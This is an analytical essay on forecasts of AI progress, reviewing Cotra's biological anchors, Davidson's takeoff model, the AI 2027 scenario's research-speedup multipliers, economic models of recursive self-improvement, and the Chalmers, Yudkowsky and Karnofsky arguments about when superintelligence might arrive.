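Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of economic tasks to AI that can do all of them would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast that this would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow less than a year later. His model therefore continues past transformative AI, where Cotra's stops, towards superintelligence.

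Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, that the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. By then even 2043 seemed late to him. Most of the forecasts he considered current fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022.

### The arithmetic of a growth rate

A simplified calculation explains how the forecast could be so far out. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years needed to cross D orders of magnitude is

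years = D / log₁₀(g)

Alexander puts the distance at about 12 orders of magnitude. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but the real figure was 10.7. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher one.

In the real models, growth rates change over time, several of the trends have upper limits, and the distance is a probability distribution. But the simple version is useful for seeing which inputs matter.

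An annual growth factor of 3.6 also seems too high for what Cotra expected after 2025. If spending doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, and if prices halve every two and a half years, they add a factor of 1.32. Multiplying these by 1.3 for algorithms gives about 2.4. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which appears to be the report card by John Crox that Alexander relies on, gives 2.5 for Davidson's original model. Alexander may have mixed up two numbers, since he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation alone.

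| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times, from *Takeoff speeds update* and close to Cotra's later rates | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times, Alexander's figure for the forecasts | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.6 times, Cotra's later rates with algorithms improving threefold | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times, Alexander's figure for actual growth | 12 | 2032 |

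The first row matches Cotra's published median, but partly by luck, because it leaves out the rapid growth she expected before 2025. The third row changes only algorithmic progress, and that removes 14 of the 30 years. Growth of 10.7 times a year is close to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues.

### What went wrong with algorithmic progress

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly good. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Alexander, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, which is a tripling every year.

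She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and had done "very little research" into its trends. Most of her evidence came from one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each model needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

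Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68% a year, so even this evidence pointed to faster progress than Cotra assumed. She deliberately chose a slower rate because image recognition has a clear benchmark that large groups of researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that hadn't been built. She also thought that such a model might require researchers to improve on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

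Her reasons were sensible, but they pushed her estimate the wrong way. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while much more was left to find at the frontier. The small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit this explanation, since the transformer's advantage over the older design grew as the target became harder.

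The episode complicates the idea that a trend already accounts for future inventions, because forecasters have to choose which trend to use. Cotra's data did include past inventions, but only in image recognition, measured against a fixed and rather old standard. The rate of improvement on a different task was several times higher. Researchers still disagree widely about the rate for language models.

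### How much the correction explains

Alexander makes fixing the forecast sound simpler than it was. He writes that correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and that Crox's recalculation with all the new figures gives AGI in 2030.

*Takeoff speeds update* made two changes to Davidson's model. The first raised the annual growth of effective compute from a factor of about 2.5 to about 12, which alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The second reduced the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which brought the forecast forward to 2030.

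The second change is much less secure. It rests on an estimate that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The essay combined this estimate with Davidson's figure for the distance between partial and full automation to calculate how much more computation full automation would need. It describes the 2.5% as "hard to ground empirically", and the possible range runs at least from 1% to 10%. With both changes, the central scenario reaches full automation in 2028. The date of 2030 is the mean of several scenarios, including one, now almost certainly wrong, in which AI automates every task by the end of 2026.

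This also casts doubt on Alexander's claim that the choice of anchor hardly matters compared with the growth rate. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes about seven years if growth is 10.7 times a year, and nearly 18 if it is 2.5 times. An error in the anchors shifts the date less when growth is faster, but seven years is still a large shift for a forecast whose date is only four years away.

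Agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the corrected model either, because AGI in 2030 is another forecast that nobody can check yet. People can check whether effective compute kept growing smoothly after 2020, and Alexander makes a good case that it did. He counts only two sharp bends in the recent history of AI. The first was in the size of training runs around 2010, before Cotra's forecast. The second was in 2024, when time horizons began growing faster as reasoning models arrived.

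He doesn't think the second bend explains the model's error, because Cotra was measuring something else. But the bend matters for the wider argument, because if past growth in time horizons had already reflected inventions of this size, reasoning models should not have changed the pace of that growth. This change favored forecasts of early dates, but another invention could be less useful than the trend requires.

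Alexander also defends the model by pointing out that no paradigm shift of the kind Eliezer Yudkowsky expected has made its calculations irrelevant. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but if the past six years contained no paradigm shift, we can't use them to judge whether effective compute would keep growing smoothly through one.

### Which criticisms held up

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law is the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has made computation cheaper. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, it will eventually be cheap enough for almost any route to AI, including a rerun of evolution. He added in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

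Alexander judges that the main objection failed because AGI seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down. This assumes that the short timelines are right. *Takeoff speeds update* forecasts that the present growth in training computation will be affordable only until around 2030, after which a single company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its next data centres. If AGI takes much longer than that, Nostalgebraist's question about what keeps the trend going becomes important again.

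Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of distributions that changed over time.

This second criticism has held up well. Cotra's estimate of the computation required ranged over 22 orders of magnitude, but she allowed much less variation in her growth rates, and one of them contained her largest error. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider typical. If she had let algorithmic progress range from 30% to 200% a year, her forecast would have clearly shown the uncertainty.

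### Would a new paradigm resume the old trend?

Alexander goes further than either model in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He argues that even if language models stall, the best forecast is to extend their current rate of progress, because a new paradigm would most likely start from wherever they stopped and continue at the same rate.

He argues that AI companies have little reason to risk money on other methods while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies tried the alternatives they already knew about. One of these would work, and growth would resume. The transformer took five years from its invention to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling it up. A method invented in 2030 could use data centres that already exist.

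The claim holds only if candidate methods are ready when progress stalls. The history of deep learning partly supports this. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of its methods decades before computers were powerful enough to make them competitive. A good idea may therefore already be in an old paper. But we know about those methods because they eventually worked, and there is no matching list of problems for which nobody had a usable proposal. Alexander's account of the incentives also weakens his claim. If companies avoid alternatives while language models are improving, they'll have tested few of them at large scale when the improvement stops. Small tests may be misleading, as they would have been for the transformer.

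Existing hardware also has to suit the new method. Today's data centres suit methods that do many similar calculations in parallel. An improved neural network would probably run well on them, but the spiking networks on brain-like hardware that Genewein and colleagues mention as a possible paradigm shift might not. Computation may not be the bottleneck, either. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could come later than her model implied if developers could afford the computation but lacked the right data or training environments. For example, a method that learns by acting in the world might need environments that nobody has built yet.

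The trend also depends on spending, which has grown quickly because each generation of models has given investors a reason to pay for the next. Investors might tolerate a few months without progress in capabilities, but several years without it would probably lead them to spend less, and growth in computation would then slow too.

Even with enough money and suitable hardware, it isn't clear why a new method would improve at the same pace as language models. It would have its own scaling law, with its own floor and rate of improvement. For progress to resume where it left off, the new method would have to match language models at roughly the amount of computation already available. After that, it could improve faster or more slowly than they did.

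Finally, one shift has to be enough. If AGI needs two or three, the delays add up, since researchers may not notice the second obstacle until they have dealt with the first. Three delays of a few months each would add only a year or so, but Alexander also allows for much longer waits, and his central estimate for an advance as large as the transformer is nine years. His argument that the old trend would resume is therefore most persuasive when a known method needs only money and computation to replace the present one.

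## The view that AI systems will find the missing ideas

Some forecasters expect AI systems to invent a new method if no known one is ready to take over when language models stall. On this view, reaching superintelligence only requires present methods to produce systems good enough at AI research to find the next method.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In the current version, the first machine only has to be good at AI research.

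Demski defends this view in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He thinks language models could "take the wheel" in research while still weak at novel problems, and their other abilities could catch up later. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the hidden assumptions behind short timelines and complains that people rarely spell out their reasoning.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. People use the term differently, as a research note by METR (2026) points out. Some apply it to any feedback, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can develop its own successor without human help, which the company says it does not yet have.

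### How *AI 2027* crosses the gap

The best-known forecast of this kind is the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its co-author Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

The calculation behind the last stretch comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, as in the scenario, and ask how long the rest would take. Their milestones are:

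- **Superhuman coder:** does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human researcher.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is further above the company's best researcher than the best is above the median, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
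- **Artificial superintelligence:** is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. (This compares it with individuals, not with organisations.)

For each gap, they estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. They then divide that estimate by a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it.

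| Milestone | Median date | Human-only years to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into 13 months.

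Suppose humans alone would need 20 years to cross a gap. If AI doubles the pace of research, crossing it takes 10 years. At 25 times the pace, it takes just under 10 months. But if humans alone would need 100 years, even a 25-fold speed-up leaves a wait of four years.

So the answer depends on how long unaided researchers would need to invent something unknown and how much AI systems would speed them up. We can't measure the first, and the systems that are supposed to provide the speed-up don't exist yet.

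In the actual forecast, the multiplier rises as the work proceeds. If it climbs exponentially from a to b while researchers cross a gap of G human-only years, then

years = G × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the three gaps in the table, the formula gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16, so the formula captures most of what their model does. The results depend heavily on the later multipliers. If the speed-up never rose above five, the same 118 years of research would take almost 24 years.

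### Where the human-only years come from

The forecast deals with unknown inventions most directly in the first gap, between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that crossing this gap is a scientific problem and not just an engineering one, in which case somebody would have to invent a new method. For example, the coder might learn too inefficiently from data, or might depend on automatic tests that don't exist for research.

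They guess that this would take humans about five years, with an 80% range of 2 to 15. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, five years of human work would take six months, and 15 years would take 18 months. They expect years rather than decades because researchers have overcome many similar barriers in the past decade, such as those between AlphaGo, which mastered Go, and the more data-efficient EfficientZero.

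That comparison is rather favourable, because a program can check who won a game, whereas they say a new method is needed partly because research is hard to grade.

For the next gap, they assume that each doubling of all the research done so far brings the same improvement. They count about 10 years of research up to an AI system as good as the company's median researcher, and another five to match its best. Those five years raise the total by half. The next jump is twice as large by definition, so the total has to rise by half twice more:

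15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of five, the same method would give 60. Doubling one guess therefore triples the result.

The last gap is the least certain. Its median is 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. The authors think the upper end is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically without more computing power. They also assume that an AI system that is extremely good at AI research would need only modest further improvement to be as good at everything else.

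Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who answered some of the same questions, expected slower progress. They put the first gap at about seven months and the second at a year, while the published forecast put each at roughly four months.

### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. To estimate the overall speedup in AI research, they multiplied several guesses about what faster coding would allow, such as smaller experiments and fewer wasted runs. They got 5.8, lowered it to 5, and described the figure as "just a guess".

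They tried three methods for the superhuman researcher. Multiplying guesses in the same way gave 417, which they rejected as too high. Two survey-based calculations gave 26 and 24, and they were surprised at how closely these agreed.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who work, or used to work, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same survey supports the multiplier of 250. Respondents thought that better judgement about experiments would by itself make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. Two jumps of that size give a factor of about 10, which raises 25 to 250.

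A disclaimer from December 2025 says the forecast relies substantially on intuition, but a date like April 2028 looks more precise than the guesses it is based on.

### What the companies have measured

AI systems already do a good deal of the research work at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which grades this work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, but none was at AL5.

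Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Even a perfect index of this kind would measure who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

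Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research companies have automated. Naam's comparison of METR's tasks with the AI companies' own work illustrates the problem.

Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. The AI Futures Project, in its second-quarter update for 2026, cites surveys in which Anthropic employees reported coding 1.25 times faster in September 2025 and 4 times faster in April 2026. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

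Kokotajlo's own estimate of the coding speedup is 2. In a simple version of the project's model, the gain above 1 doubles every five months until coding is 20 times faster, when AI can replace the company's human programmers. This takes 21 months from a starting speedup of 2, and 44 months from 1.04. The project's authors accept that doubling coding speed would speed up AI research as a whole by much less, because experiments need computing power.

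### How strong the feedback has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists work out when the loop would keep accelerating by itself, even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Their condition can be written as

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

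Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Because the terms are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and has been rising recently.

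Nine is 60% of 15. Taken at face value, this means that an improvement in AI leads to further improvements worth 60% of the first, then 36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain, including the original. That would be a large boost, but the further gains would fade without new people or chips. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR calls the calibration "very loose".

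AI could find the missing ideas sooner even if the feedback from AI progress to further progress is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites an Alignment Forum calculation in which this feedback is 0.7, and progress would keep accelerating only if it were above 1. In that calculation, fully automated research still produces 3.5 years of progress in its first year, with no additional computing power.

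The pace of progress is also a poor guide to whether the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. This number can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1.

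### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that research has diminishing returns. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better machines may only maintain the old rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call it a strong assumption that growth rates would keep rising. They note that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

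The record of other industries supports Thorstad. Steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report similar findings for software and AI algorithms when they exclude AI's contribution to research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for diminishing returns, which is partly why their human-only gaps grow from 4 to 19 to 95 years. But they expect AI researchers to improve faster than the problems get harder. The disagreement is about r, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles when total research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling in value comes faster than the last.

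Their median for r is 4, which means that doubling the total research done so far would make AI labour 16 times as valuable. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 but later fell to 1.2, at which the same doubling would make AI labour only 2.3 times as valuable. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, thought that r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experiments.

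Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher number by arguing that Davidson mainly measures how much less computation it now takes to match old systems. New algorithms can also do things that the old ones could not have done with any amount of computation. This is a fair point, but it makes r even harder to measure, because the largest gains would be in abilities that no system has yet.

### The limits of experiments

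More researchers don't help much if they're all waiting for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that never reached a public product. Attempts to estimate how far extra labour can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive.

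Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the related objection that as a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, a larger share of the effort is lost to repetition and other inefficiencies. It therefore predicts that AI progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments are a bottleneck. Adjusting the results of informal polls, they estimate that frontier researchers with a tenth of their present computing power would work at 40% of their present speed. Their main reply is that AI could choose better experiments. If every experiment were twice as valuable, research would go twice as fast without more computers. They think the best possible judgement could be at least a thousand times better than the best humans' judgement.

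Much therefore depends on judgement, which they themselves consider harder to automate than coding. The evidence so far is mixed. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Models did badly at METR's evaluation-design task, which has no such answers.

### Automating the wrong research

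Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose that training a model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computation, the total would fall only by half. Some improvements are also limited because little room for them remains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

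They expect AI to help most with work where it can easily check the results, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. I think this is the most serious problem for the view, because a paradigm shift may well require a new architecture. AI systems could make language models far more efficient without getting much closer to finding what will replace them.

The faster progress might also stay within AI research. The economists distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate alone. They think progress might eventually spill over, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most skills to transfer. METR says the evidence for any of these obstacles is not overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

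### How the authors grade themselves

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions so that people could check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the predictions, while company valuations and scores on a leading coding benchmark were behind.

The speed-up in AI research, the measure that matters most here, was also behind schedule. The scenario projected that software research would be 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026, but the authors had started from too high a figure. They published before a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and later estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that it really wished it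 had better estimates.

Its dates have since moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it projected smaller research speed-ups before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

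The second-quarter update raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. But it also forecast a somewhat slower final stretch to superintelligence, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software. The grades don't yet cover the multipliers of 25 and above, since even in the scenario the superhuman coder doesn't arrive until March 2027.

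## The view that superintelligence is foreseeable but its date and design are not

Cotra, Kokotajlo and the people who extend METR's trend all try to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Others are just as sure that superintelligence is coming but think nobody can know when, or what sort of system it will be. They rely less on trend curves than on general facts, above all that human brains exist.

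People often predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. Anyone can say that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess, though hardly anyone could name the winning moves. The prediction is safe because so many sequences of moves lead to a win for the grandmaster. Anyone making this argument about superintelligence has to show that many routes lead there, or at least that no single obstacle blocks them all.

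### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), shortly before deep learning took over AI research. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon afterwards be AI far beyond human level.

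He uses "far beyond" to mean at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. This compares AI with individuals, not with organisations. He gives only a loose timescale of centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. If Amodei's call for a slowdown led to a permanent worldwide ban, that would be a defeater. The conclusion is therefore stronger than the claim that superintelligence is possible, but weaker than the claim that it will come.

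### From evolution to engineering

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. He also argues that the brain is a kind of machine that people could eventually copy in a computer, even if they didn't understand why it was intelligent.

The brain is strong evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, but poor evidence about how hard it is to invent. It evolved over hundreds of millions of years, across a planet full of animals. Cotra estimated that repeating that process would take 10^41 FLOP, more than 10^17 times the computation used for GPT-3.

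Because of a selection effect, we also can't infer from our own existence whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it evolved on their planet, even if that happens on only one planet in a billion.

Copying the brain avoids this problem, because engineers would start from evolution's result without repeating the search. They would still need extremely detailed scans and a good model of what each cell does. The first premise looks fairly safe over centuries, but neither argument is much help in predicting the next ten years.

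### Can the method be extended?

The second premise depends on whether people reach human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

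Chalmers expected most other methods to be extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Even emulated brains might help indirectly, because people could run them faster or in large groups and set them to work on a better method.

Language models are a good test of this premise because their training combines both kinds of method. Learning to predict human text resembles emulation, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can go beyond human level. Whether the premise holds may therefore depend on which method brings a system to human level. If imitation does, AI could match most experts and then improve only on tasks that can be checked automatically.

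A method that can be extended in principle may also be too expensive to extend easily. In the simple scaling law with α at an illustrative 0.05, halving the error above the floor takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. A company that reaches AGI by spending nearly everything it can raise may have to wait for cheaper chips or better algorithms before going further. Chalmers allows decades for this, while *AI 2027* allows months.

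The third premise is that more intelligent systems are at least proportionally better at designing their successors. If instead the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the gains add up to a little over 20%, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse, so Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns applies here too. Improving one method step by step may also produce only the best version of that method. A failure of the third premise wouldn't rule out superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because faster and more numerous copies might still outperform large organisations.

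### Yudkowsky's three factors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explains why it is so hard to add a date to an argument like this. He imagines himself debating forecasters from 1988 to 2020. He agrees with them that AGI will come eventually, because people keep making slow progress on the problem and the brain shows that it has a solution. He writes that this is "not a logical necessity", but it is the way to bet.

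He thinks timing is much harder to predict. Some people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons but did not predict that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years before each arrived, others were still saying it was 50 years away. Similarly, someone could have worried about a pandemic for years without being able to predict that one would start in November 2019.

For AGI, he says, the date depends on three things:

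- how much computation is available;
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms;
- how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge.

If C(t) is the computation available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge and R the computation required, AGI becomes feasible in the first year when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Yudkowsky expects the available computation to overtake the amount needed for superintelligence, because the first grows while the second falls as knowledge accumulates. Both trends could level off before they meet. The reason to think they won't is that the brain shows a physical system of modest size can produce general intelligence.

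Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but Moravec's 1988 forecast shows how little that helps them predict when AGI will arrive. He expected the best supercomputers to perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, which was his estimate of the human brain's speed. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but AGI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke, his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the IQ needed today. Similarly, Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Even if we knew that effective compute would grow exactly tenfold each year, the possible dates would be spread over about 22 years.

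The third factor can also change form when the method changes. When Moravec wrote, chess programs worked by searching through possible moves, so he had no reason to account for enormous training runs. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. Its designers had no standard way to get much better predictions by using far more computation to train one big network.

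Cotra included algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky objected that if this were right, researchers could have matched GPT-2 using methods from before the transformer and only about twice the computation. Gundlach and colleagues later found in experiments that the transformer's advantage was far more than twofold, which supports him on this point.

### Why he still expected AGI early

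Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that Cotra's date of about 2050 was too late. If deep learning leads to AGI, he expected this to happen fairly soon, probably before 2040 (a date he followed with three question marks). If it doesn't, he thought three decades was long enough for an intensively researched field to find something better. He argued that researchers adopt new methods because they are cheaper or work sooner, so nobody would pay for the enormous training run in Cotra's calculation in either case.

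He thinks knowledge usually grows and is seldom lost. A forecaster in 2006 might have known no route to AGI that took less computation than repeating evolution, at roughly 10^43 operations. By 2020, training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, had cut that estimate by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected later discoveries to cut it further.

Yudkowsky points out a gap in the argument through an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. New methods reduce the computation needed for an approach that works, but Yudkowsky also doubted that Cotra's approach would work at all. If it doesn't, AGI might need more computation than she estimated, or ideas that take longer to find. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this and makes two separate claims instead of one. Biological estimates provide very little information about the date, and his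 own view of the field suggests that 2050 is too late.

His early expectation is therefore an informed hunch and doesn't follow from the three factors. He declined to give a median year, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that he made the economist Bryan Caplan a not entirely serious offer of even odds on 2030.

Most forecasts have since moved in his direction, but mainly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed. He also guessed that scaling the exact GPT design up to the size of a brain would yield roughly the ability he expected of GPT-4, and that progress would then level off. Nobody has really tested this, because developers added reinforcement learning to the training instead of only enlarging the network. Their success is evidence against treating his guess as a sign that deep learning was near its limits.

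### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, thought most of this criticism was misdirected. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes passages where Cotra allows for entirely different methods. He had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model was useful, even though he agreed that it had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out.

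The idea is simple. Suppose one route to transformative AI becomes affordable in 2050. Somebody may find a cheaper route first, but unknown routes can't make the known one more expensive. The first arrival should therefore come no later than about 2050:

T(first) = min(T(known route), T(other routes)) ≤ T(known route)

Karnofsky calls this a "soft upper bound" because developers also need suitable data and time to solve practical problems. Cotra therefore expected her model to overestimate the chances in the near term, but she expected it to underestimate them later in the century. On balance she treated the result as a rough central estimate, which helps explain why Yudkowsky attacked it as a prediction of the date.

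The bound holds only if the known route works. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT design probably wouldn't be enough, but thought something fairly close to it was a strong candidate. This is his real disagreement with Yudkowsky, and the progress of language models since 2021 supports Karnofsky's view without settling the matter. The other weak point is training data. A reader objected that nobody knew what data or simulated environments would teach an AI system the hardest skills, and Karnofsky found this more compelling than Yudkowsky's main criticisms.

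Readers also argued about whether a very high upper bound on the computation needed is useful. One suggested that if the only known limit is 20 orders of magnitude away, a forecaster might spread the probability evenly and give each order 5%, or 2.5% if the limit is 40 orders away. Another replied that a forecaster can infer almost nothing about how much computation a clever method needs from how much a brute-force one needs. The even spread is a defensible starting point for someone with no other information, but it should not outweigh direct evidence about existing systems.

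Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's date because it almost perfectly fitted a half-joking law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that the historical forecasts don't follow the law very closely and that his own median was 40 years away. He also thought that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he then expected, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much better than assuming that nothing would happen.

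He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that paradigms had changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. Deep learning still dominates five years later.

### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Yudkowsky says little about what might replace today's deep learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks that once such an algorithm starts to look relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which ten people could do in three years at most.

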